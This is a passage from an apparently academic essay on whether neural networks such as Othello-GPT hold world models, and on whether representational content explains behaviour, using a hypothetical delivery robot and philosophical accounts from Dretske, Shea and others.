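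The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced these well-described neurons with the predictions of their trees, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the neurons, especially in layers 5 and 6. A move to a given square may be legal because of a diagonal line in one position and a row in another, so the researchers also switched off the neurons whose trees matched one such pattern. They then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. For the 48 squares outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of the matching positions and 8% of the others.

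The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe. But the probability usually fell by much less than this, so the network must have other ways of recognising the same legal moves. More than half the neurons in layer 5 were below the 70% threshold, perhaps because their rules are too long for a small tree or because they don't follow rules of this kind.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell describes a world model as a compressed model that captures causes and can be run forward to make predictions. She borrows a scale from MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas that ranks models by the questions people can answer with them. A lookup table ranks lowest because it only stores answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the sun, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator can show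 how the Earth's orbit would change if the sun were heavier.

Mitchell takes the evidence for Othello-GPT's board state seriously. She and some collaborators tried to disprove the finding that a linear probe can read "mine" and "yours", and failed. But if the students are right, she thinks the network is less like an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, than like Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles. The network's rules would not carry over to a ten-by-ten board. She suggests that people form more general models partly because, unlike a large network, they can't remember so many special rules.

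### Can local rules make up a model?

Othello-GPT has an internal board state as well as rule neurons. A decision tree that tests whether E2 is "mine" describes a neuron that responds to what is on E2. The researchers also built trees that used the network's own board state, as read by a probe, and these worked about as well as trees that used the real board. According to the researchers, the first five layers build up the board state, and the rule neurons in the next two layers use it to find legal moves.

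Edits to the board state support this view, because changing one disc alters the predicted moves in several directions at once. If each rule had its own record of the discs, changing one record would leave the others unchanged. The rules seem to share a single board, which gives the network a coherent state even though it has no short, general method for computing it. Mitchell is therefore right about how the network updates the board, but the criticism doesn't count against the board state itself.

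A local rule can also be general. The Sokoban network uses the same weights everywhere on the board to extend a plan from one square to the next. Newton's law is local in a similar sense, since it determines a planet's next movement from its present state. Othello-GPT has many rules partly because its design doesn't make it treat all squares alike.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models use simple and sophisticated mechanisms side by side. They think we should ask which mechanism performs a given task, rather than whether a model as a whole understands or merely imitates. They also point out that one kind of mechanism can replace the other. Some small networks rely on memorised training examples for a long time, then abruptly start to solve new ones, usually as their internal workings become simpler. So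 if a network used rules of thumb at one stage, or on one task, we can infer little from that about what else it can do.

### What a capable agent must have learned

If rules of thumb were enough for every purpose, an agent could be good at a wide range of tasks without learning how its environment works. *General agents contain world models* proves that, under certain conditions, this is impossible. It defines a world model as an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem assumes the following:

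- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its rules don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The next state depends only on the current state and the action, and the agent can observe the current state completely.
- The agent always makes the same choice when it has the same goal and the same history.
- For every goal made up of at most n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. These goals include choices, such as "fix the machine or find an engineer".

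The agent's choices then determine an estimate for every transition, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an action works half the time and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.075. The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals.

In the proof, we get the estimate by giving the agent pairs of incompatible goals and observing which one it pursues. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that is easy to follow. Suppose the vacuum cleaner gets over a raised door sill in 68% of attempts. We ask it to make nine attempts and to succeed either exactly five times or exactly six, and its first action shows which it has chosen. Six is more likely, so a competent agent chooses six. If we then offer it a choice between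 exactly six and exactly seven, it chooses six again. These choices imply that the true probability is between 0.6 and 0.7, and the procedure returns the midpoint, 0.65.

The result doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can be optimal even when we can't infer anything about the probabilities from its choices. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment.

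The theorem is compatible with the Manhattan results. A network that gets lost after a few detours can't reach its destination from every intersection, so it doesn't meet the theorem's condition on success. The theorem can be true and the sceptic still right if current networks are less generally capable than their performance on familiar tasks suggests.

A sceptic can also accept the theorem and deny that it shows anything about representation. It proves that someone who could put enough questions to the agent could work out the probabilities from its answers. They could do the same with an enormous lookup table that listed the best first action for every goal and state, even though no single entry would represent any of the probabilities and nothing would calculate with them. *General agents contain world models* acknowledges that the theorem doesn't show how an agent uses the model, for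 example whether the agent plans with it.

This reply is correct, and it matters for nearly all the views of content discussed so far, because they assign content to vehicles and the theorem doesn't identify one. The theorem has practical force because a real network has too little room to store the table, which needs a separate answer for every long goal. If the network meets the conditions, it therefore probably computes its answers from something more compact. Researchers would still have to examine and edit the network's internals to find out whether that something contains states for particular probabilities.

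Lu and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which is that no realistic agent is equally good at everything. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal and decides only from its goal and the current state, then for any δ below 1 there is some sufficiently long goal on which it breaks the limit. They therefore prove a separate result for each transition. If the agent does well on goals that depend only on that transition, and δ is below 0.5, the error is at most:

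|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For the agent with 101 sub-goals and 90% success, this gives about 0.037 instead of 0.075. They show that where an agent does badly, its behaviour also fits models that are wrong about the environment, so we can't tell from it which model the agent has, if any.

In one experiment, the researchers identified the parts of a maze where an agent passed their test. The agent took nearly the best route to a key and a door placed in those parts, but often went round in circles when they put a pen and paper in parts where it had failed. This illustrates a patchy model but doesn't show that patchy models arise in neural networks, because the agent planned with explicit tables of probabilities that the researchers had compiled from a limited number of random moves. Researchers also need to know the true probability before they can use the procedure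 to certify that the agent's estimate is good.

### Narrower content or more errors?

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's floor plan is accurate in furnished rooms but not on the patio, where the readout puts the robot two metres from the window when it is ten metres away. We could say that the state means what it always means and is wrong. Or we could say that its content only ever concerned furnished rooms, so it isn't wrong on the patio.

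Narrowing the content by adding the furnished room to it doesn't remove the error. If the state means "in a furnished room and two metres from the window", both parts are false on the patio. The content avoids the error only if it is conditional, such as "if this is a furnished room, the window is two metres away". This resembles the mirror clause, so we would need evidence for the condition besides the failures themselves.

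The robot's behaviour on the patio can provide that evidence. If it steers as it would two metres from a window, its later layers are processing the state as they do indoors, which is evidence that the state has the same content as it does indoors and is in error on the patio. If the activations on the patio are unlike any that occur indoors, and they do not affect the later layers, the robot probably has no representation of its position there. An experimenter could apply the same reasoning to a taxi network that predicts an illegal turn after a detour.

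| What a probe reads after the detour | The illegal turn | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong intersection | Would be legal at that intersection | The state has its usual content and is false |
| The right intersection | Occurs whichever route led there | The state is correct, but the rules that use it fail |
| The right intersection | Occurs only after certain routes | Later layers respond to the route as well as the place |
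| No clear intersection | Follows no pattern | The network has lost track of its position |

If the network's internal state misrepresents the taxi's location, changing it to represent the correct intersection should also make the next turn legal, as in Harding's test for misrepresentation. The low compression scores suggest that, in the networks trained on efficient routes, predictions often depend on how the taxi reached an intersection. A state that a probe labels with an intersection may therefore partly represent the route taken there.

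On Shea's view, the training history also bears on the choice. A frog that snaps at a pellet makes a mistake even if none of its ancestors ever met a pellet, so unfamiliar conditions don't by themselves narrow what a state represents. In the taxi data, the taxi always reached a given corner by an efficient route, but which streets leave the corner doesn't depend on how the taxi got there. If a state helped the network predict legal turns by tracking the corner, it represents the corner, and its failures after detours are errors. If the network succeeded by matching recent turns to familiar sequences, no state represented the corner.

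Sometimes the pattern of a network's errors does suggest that it represents something other than the full state of the game. Vafa and colleagues (2025) took networks that could already predict Othello moves and trained them to report the whole board. The reported boards often contained mistakes but still had exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. On made-up tasks, the networks also tended to give more similar answers for two different boards when those boards had the same legal moves. The internal states they used for these tasks may therefore represent which moves are legal rather than where every disc is.

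That conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to the states that experimenters edited in Othello-GPT, because those edits changed individual discs. A network could represent discs in its middle layers and legal moves near its output, and brief training on a new task may rely mostly on the legal moves. Vafa and colleagues also found that training on Othello moves helped a transformer learn new tasks about the board. It identified whether there were more black or white discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a transformer without that training. Legal moves alone are a poor guide to the number of discs, so the network must have kept more information about the board than its predicted boards suggested.

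## Does the content explain the behaviour, or only the state that carries it?

Suppose a network steers a delivery robot round an office, and one of its internal states represents whether the door ahead is open. The robot comes to a shut glass door. Because the glass is clean and the room behind it is lit, the state takes a value it normally has for an open door, and the robot drives into the glass.

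Most people would say that the robot hit the door because it represented the door as open. An engineer could explain the same movement without mentioning doors. Suppose the state consists of two activations, x and y, and the later layers send the robot forward when x + y is greater than 1 and through the corridor otherwise. At the glass door, x is 0.9 and y is 0.7, so the robot goes forward. The calculation would be the same if these activations represented something else, such as the floor being clean.

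The robot learned by reinforcement in a building with only wooden doors, where it was rewarded for reaching a room and penalised for hitting something. On many views, this history helps to make the state about doors. But the training is over, and only the present activations and weights control the robot's wheels.

### The content causation problem

O'Brien (2015), in *How Does Mind Matter?*, calls this the *content causation problem*. He states it for brains, as a conflict between three widely held claims. Applied to the robot, they are:

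1. The state causes the robot's behaviour in virtue of its content.
2. The network's intrinsic properties do not determine that content.
3. The network causes the robot's behaviour in virtue of its intrinsic properties.

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings and its past. The value of x, 0.9, is intrinsic to the network. How x varies with doors depends on the network's surroundings, and the robot's training rewards for getting through doors are part of its past, so neither is intrinsic.

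A cause can have a meaning that plays no part in producing its effect. *Representation and Mental Representation* (Rupert, 2018) discusses the philosopher Fred Dretske's example of an opera singer whose voice breaks a glass. The words she sings have meanings, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant.

The three claims conflict only if we assume that when the activations are enough to produce the movement, nothing else can also cause it. Even so, many philosophers have preferred to give up one of the claims. Some reject the third by describing behaviour more broadly, as "driving into a shut door" rather than "turning the wheels". The most popular response, according to O'Brien, is to revise the second by looking for a *narrow content* that depends only on intrinsic properties. But if the state would keep that content in any surroundings, the content hardly seems to be about doors.

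Others accept that content explains behaviour without causing it. Shea discusses Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's example of a square peg that won't go into a round hole. The peg's squareness explains why it won't fit, although on their view other physical properties of the wood are the cause. Shea warns against assuming that only the more detailed level contains real causes. That assumption would rule out activations as causes in favour of voltages, and voltages in favour of more basic physics. This is a good defence of higher-level descriptions of the network, but it doesn't yet show why a description that mentions the door, or the robot's training, should help to explain the movement.

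### The right amount of detail

One answer starts from intervention, which is what we do when we edit activations. Bernache (2025), in *An epiphenomenalist argument against output theories of mental content*, quotes the philosopher James Woodward's definition of causation. On this definition, C causes E in given circumstances if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. Geiger and colleagues take the same approach, treating computational explanation as a search for the differences that matter to an outcome.

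Stephen Yablo added that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, including what the effect needed and nothing more. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle. It would also have pecked at a crimson one, so the triangle's being red is a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet.

We can apply this test to the robot by editing x and y.

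| x | y | x + y | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | forward |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | forward |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | forward |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | round by the corridor |

The value x = 0.9 is too specific to be the proportional cause, because the robot would also have gone forward with other values. It went forward because the sum was greater than 1. A probe would read every state with such a sum as "open", so saying that the robot represented the door as open groups these states correctly. A complete list of the activations would contain more information but would not show which parts mattered.

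However, "x + y is greater than 1" is still a description of activations. Geiger and colleagues note Shea's suggestion that a vehicle may be a set of points in activation space rather than one pattern. An engineer could call this set "state 17" and say state 17 sends the robot forward. The edits support that statement just as well as the one about an open door. So proportionality helps us find the vehicle, but it doesn't show that what the vehicle represents makes a difference to behaviour.

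The content can also be too general to explain the behaviour. If the robot reads a notice saying the door is open, a state in its language system may have the same content without affecting the wheels. To explain the movement, we would have to say which of the two states was active.

### Structure that matches its target

O'Brien looks for content in the internal structure that causes behaviour. His example is a thermostat whose metal strip bends as the temperature changes, closing a circuit when the room gets cold. Temperature causes changes in the strip, and the strip's curvature also matches the temperature, rising and falling with it. He argues that this match explains why the thermostat works. A strip that warmed up without changing shape would be useless, while one whose curvature happened to match the temperature would still control the furnace.

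The robot's state can have a similar structure. Suppose the robot is 50 cm wide, and for ordinary doors x + y equals the width of the gap divided by 50 cm. A gap of 45 cm gives 0.9 and a gap of 80 cm gives 1.6, so the threshold of 1 is where the robot just fits. Wider gaps give larger sums, and the later layers respond to the size of the sum, so the structure that matches the doors also controls the wheels.

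This removes some of the mystery, since the ordering of the sums is intrinsic to the network. But structural correspondences are easy to find, and the numbers alone don't determine that they represent gaps between doors and their frames. Resemblance also has trouble explaining the collision, because the state at the glass door matches a gap of 80 cm when the actual gap is zero. The robot still goes forward, so a match with the actual door can't be what moved it. Resemblance better explains why the robot usually gets through doors than why it moved forward this time.

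### Getting through the door

So far we have tried to explain the movement. We might also want to explain the result, which depends on the door as well as the network.

| What the state represents | Actual door | Movement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | forward | enters the room |
| open | shut | forward | hits the door |
| shut | open | round by the corridor | arrives late |
| shut | shut | round by the corridor | arrives by the only free route |

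The movement depends only on the state, but its success depends on whether the state is correct. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski use this difference to argue that the similarity between an internal structure and its target is a cause of success. As Bernache reports their argument, changing the structure affects success only by changing how well the structure matches its target, and a suitable change in the surroundings can restore the match.

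Bernache objects that the same is true of parts that represent nothing. If we widen the robot's body to 90 cm, the robot will hit the frames of 80 cm doorways, and if we then widen the doorways, it will get through again. Its success depends on the match between body and doorway, yet nobody thinks the body represents the doorway.

The objection shows that dependence on a match is not enough for content. The two cases still differ, because the robot's state changes when it meets a different door and its body does not. This change in state is why the robot gets through some doors and avoids others. To show that the state has content, we therefore need evidence that it carries information about doors, as well as evidence that success depends on the match.

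But we could explain the collision just by saying that x + y was 1.6 and the door was shut. Shea argues that we then miss patterns that we could describe using content. Doors look different from different angles and in different light, so many camera images lead to the same state. The robot can also enter a room using many wheel movements. If we trace each image to its movement, we get a long list of separate causal chains and overlook what they have in common, which is that the door is open and the robot ends up inside. Shea compares this to watching a teenager's thumbs during a video game without seeing the screen. The movements look random until we relate them to what is happening in the game.

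He contrasts these cases with a rifle. A finger pulls the trigger, the firing pin moves, and the bullet leaves the barrel. Saying that the pin represents the finger's movement would only relabel the steps of the mechanical explanation. The robot's state is different because it connects many kinds of input with many ways of reaching the same result.

Egan, who regards content as a gloss, holds that the correlations already explain the robot's success. Shea replies that correlation, robust success and a history of learning tend to occur together. If we know a robot has all three, we can expect it to handle other doors like those it trained on. Listing the three separately misses this, and a critic who accepts the combination but won't call it representation disagrees only about terminology.

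In a 2021 reply to Shea, Rupert questions whether success is what cognitive science explains. For example, people just shown the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it may be more likely to write "lamp" when asked to name furniture. Psychologists want to explain this effect, which is neither a success nor a failure. Similarly, meteorologists don't explain the badness of hurricanes, even though people call them bad.

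Rupert is probably right that researchers can study a pattern without judging it as success or failure. They could ask why the robot ends up inside some rooms and against the doors of others. The explanation would still have to relate the state to the door. His objection therefore counts against requiring every explanation in terms of content to refer to success, but it doesn't make the state's relation to the world irrelevant.

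### Why the state drives the wheels

Dretske instead asks why this state sends the robot forward rather than making it turn or ring a bell. He distinguishes a *triggering cause*, which sets off a process, from a *structuring cause*, which explains why the system is set up to go through that process. In his example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes of that movement.

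Rupert explains how Dretske uses this distinction. A state v carries the information that i when the probability of i, given v, is 1:

P(i | v) = 1

For the robot, i has to include everything that can activate the state, so it is something like "the door is open, or it is made of clean glass with a lit room behind it". Information in this sense is never false. But in training, the robot was rewarded when doors were open, and those rewards strengthened the connection between the state and the forward movement. On Dretske's account, this gave the state the function of indicating open doors, which it can fail to perform, as it does at the glass door. The activations trigger the movement, and the content explains why such activations trigger it.

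On this account, content helps explain behaviour without competing with the activations. In a passage that Beckermann quotes, however, Dretske allows that machines and dogs can respond to meaningful signs but denies that the meaning explains what they do. Even so, his account of learning seems to support the view that content helps explain this robot's behaviour, because the robot's own rewarded attempts created the connection. Rupert's version of the account suits trained networks even better. He holds that carrying information about something becomes mental representation partly through distinctively cognitive processes, and one of his examples is backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights.

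Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, doubts that we are asking about someone's past when we ask why they acted. If we learned that a person had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain what they did by their reasons. He also points out that the same belief can lead to different actions, depending on what else a person believes and wants. Someone who thinks you have insulted them may answer back, plan revenge or do nothing. Likewise, a robot that represents a door as open might go through it, or push it shut if its job is to lock up.

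Dretske's simple picture, in which rewards connect one state to one movement, can't explain this variety. Network training may do better. If the robot trains with several goals, training adjusts how the door state combines with the state for the current goal, so the training history can explain a flexible role as well as a fixed response. But that history would explain only why the door state can play this role. We would also need the robot's present goal to explain why it pushed the door this evening.

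### Does use come before content?

Ludwig has a deeper objection. On Dretske's account, the state acquires its content only once it has come to control the movement, so it is circular to explain that control by the content. The state came to control the movement because it correlated with open doors during training.

Bernache extends this objection to all theories on which a state's effects determine its content, including Shea's. If the state means "open" because of how the robot uses it, its meaning "open" can't explain why the robot uses it that way. Bernache grants that such states may really have content, but argues that the content is a by-product of processes that would run just as well without it.

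One way out would be to show that the content exists before the network learns to use it. According to Bernache, Robert Cummins and colleagues argue that a network can learn to exploit content its patterns already have, since otherwise its early responses would not count as errors to correct. Bernache answers that a response can be an error even if the input pattern has no content. This seems right about our robot, because when it hits a door early in training, the penalty is enough to change the weights, whether or not x and y have content yet. The activations may carry information about doors before the later layers learn to use it, but Dretske and Shea both require more than information for content.

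The idleness objection therefore succeeds against the claim that content explains how the state first came to control the wheels. The earlier correlation explains that, and an engineer with the training records could cite it directly. The objection is weaker against explanations of later events. This evening's collision did not help give the state its content, so it isn't circular to say that the robot hit the door because its state was false. That explains the collision without giving the content any extra influence over the wheels.

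### A defence from neuroscience

Scientists might need content in their explanations even if it adds no causal force of its own. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts two conditions that Egan sets for content to belong to a scientific theory. First, scientists must use content to tell states apart, so that changing the content would change the system itself. Second, a natural relation, not the explainer's convenience, must determine the content. He argues that a 2017 study of face recognition in macaques meets both conditions.

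In that study, Le Chang and Doris Tsao described faces by 50 numbers. Half of them measured shape, such as the position of the hairline and the eyes, and the other half measured appearance, such as the texture of the skin. Some brain cells responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Chang and Tsao concluded that both kinds perform the same operation, a weighted sum:

response = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a₅₀s₅₀

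The numbers s₁ to s₅₀ describe the face, and a₁ to a₅₀ are the cell's weights. Heemskerk argues that because both kinds of cell perform the same operation, the scientists distinguish them by their contents.

We could reply that different weights make different mathematical functions. Heemskerk answers that the list of weights would tell us little about how the animal recognises faces unless we knew which facial feature each weight applies to. Egan could still count those relations to features as correlations, which she already allows into the theory. But Heemskerk points out that a cell correlates with far too many things, such as hands, which usually come with faces but play no part in recognising them.

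He therefore limits content to what earlier parts of the system can detect and later parts can decode. Suppose a cell fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the cells that receive its signals respond the same way to any rate of 50 or more. A scientist with an electrode could tell the colours apart, but the rest of the brain could not, so the difference is not part of the content. Chang and Tsao decoded about 200 cells linearly and proposed that the brain does the same. Heemskerk accepts that this proposal needs further testing.

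Researchers can test this more easily in a network. If a probe can read the door's colour from the robot's activations, they can edit the activations to change that colour and see whether any later layer responds. His argument for content of this kind is good, because we can't explain how the robot gets through doors without saying which of its activations track the gap. He also treats "face" as a loose label, because the study precisely defines only "shape" and "appearance". By the same standard, the robot's state would represent a gap of a certain width rather than an open door.

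But his argument doesn't support every theory of content. If two identical networks had different histories, Dretske and Shea could assign them different contents, even though both networks would process inputs in the same way. By Heemskerk's test, that difference in content would not help explain how the networks work.

### Changing one fact at a time

The glass door lets us separate these explanations. In each row of the table, one fact differs from the original case.

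| Change | Movement | Result | The state, for Shea |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | forward | hits the glass | false |
| x and y swap values | forward | hits the glass | false |
| An edit sets x to 0.2 and y to 0.1 | round by the corridor | arrives by another route | true |
| Someone opens the door | forward | enters the room | true |
| Training rewarded the robot for reaching lit glass | forward | reaches the glass | true |
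| The weights arose by chance | forward | hits the glass | no content yet |

The activations and weights explain the movement in every row. When someone opens the door, the network stays the same but the result changes. The content explains that change because opening the door made the content true.

In the fifth row, the robot has the same weights but learned to clean windows, so its state plausibly represents lit glass ahead. It bumps into the same door with the same force, but this time it has succeeded. We can predict the bump without knowing the robot's history, but we need the history to know which description is right.

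In the last row, no training produced the weights, so the only answer to Dretske's question about why the state drives the wheels is chance. For Shea, the robot, like any simple system without a history, has not yet made a mistake. A resemblance theorist can say that the state still matches gaps between doors and their frames, and an interventionist will find that the same differences matter to the robot's movements. The missing history therefore doesn't affect our explanation of how the robot moves this evening. It does remove a reason for trusting the robot in the next building, because training on many doors would have been evidence that it could handle more of them.

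Activation edits can therefore support some of the four answers more fully than others.

| Answer | What it helps to explain | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | which feature of the state controls the movement | edits to the activations |
| Resemblance | why the movements suit gaps of different widths | graded edits, and measurements of the gaps |
| Shea | why the robot enters some rooms and hits other doors | edits with the door open and shut, and evidence of what counts as success |
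| Dretske | why the state came to control the wheels | training records or new training runs |

Editing Othello-GPT's activations gives direct evidence about which features of its state control its predictions. The researchers also knew that the model was trained to predict moves in legal games, so they had grounds for calling an illegal prediction a failure. Outsiders can edit the activations of many large published models too, but they know much less about how the developers trained them.

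To test Dretske's answer, an experimenter could keep the layers that produce x and y, reset the later layers and retrain them in two ways. One robot would receive x and y as usual. The other would receive values recorded at another door chosen at random, so that the state took the same range of values but carried no information about the door ahead. If only the first robot learned to go forward when x + y was greater than 1, the state's correlation with doors would help to explain the connection between the state and the movement. Dretske would count this as content helping to explain the behaviour, but Ludwig would say that the correlation had established the connection before the state had any content.
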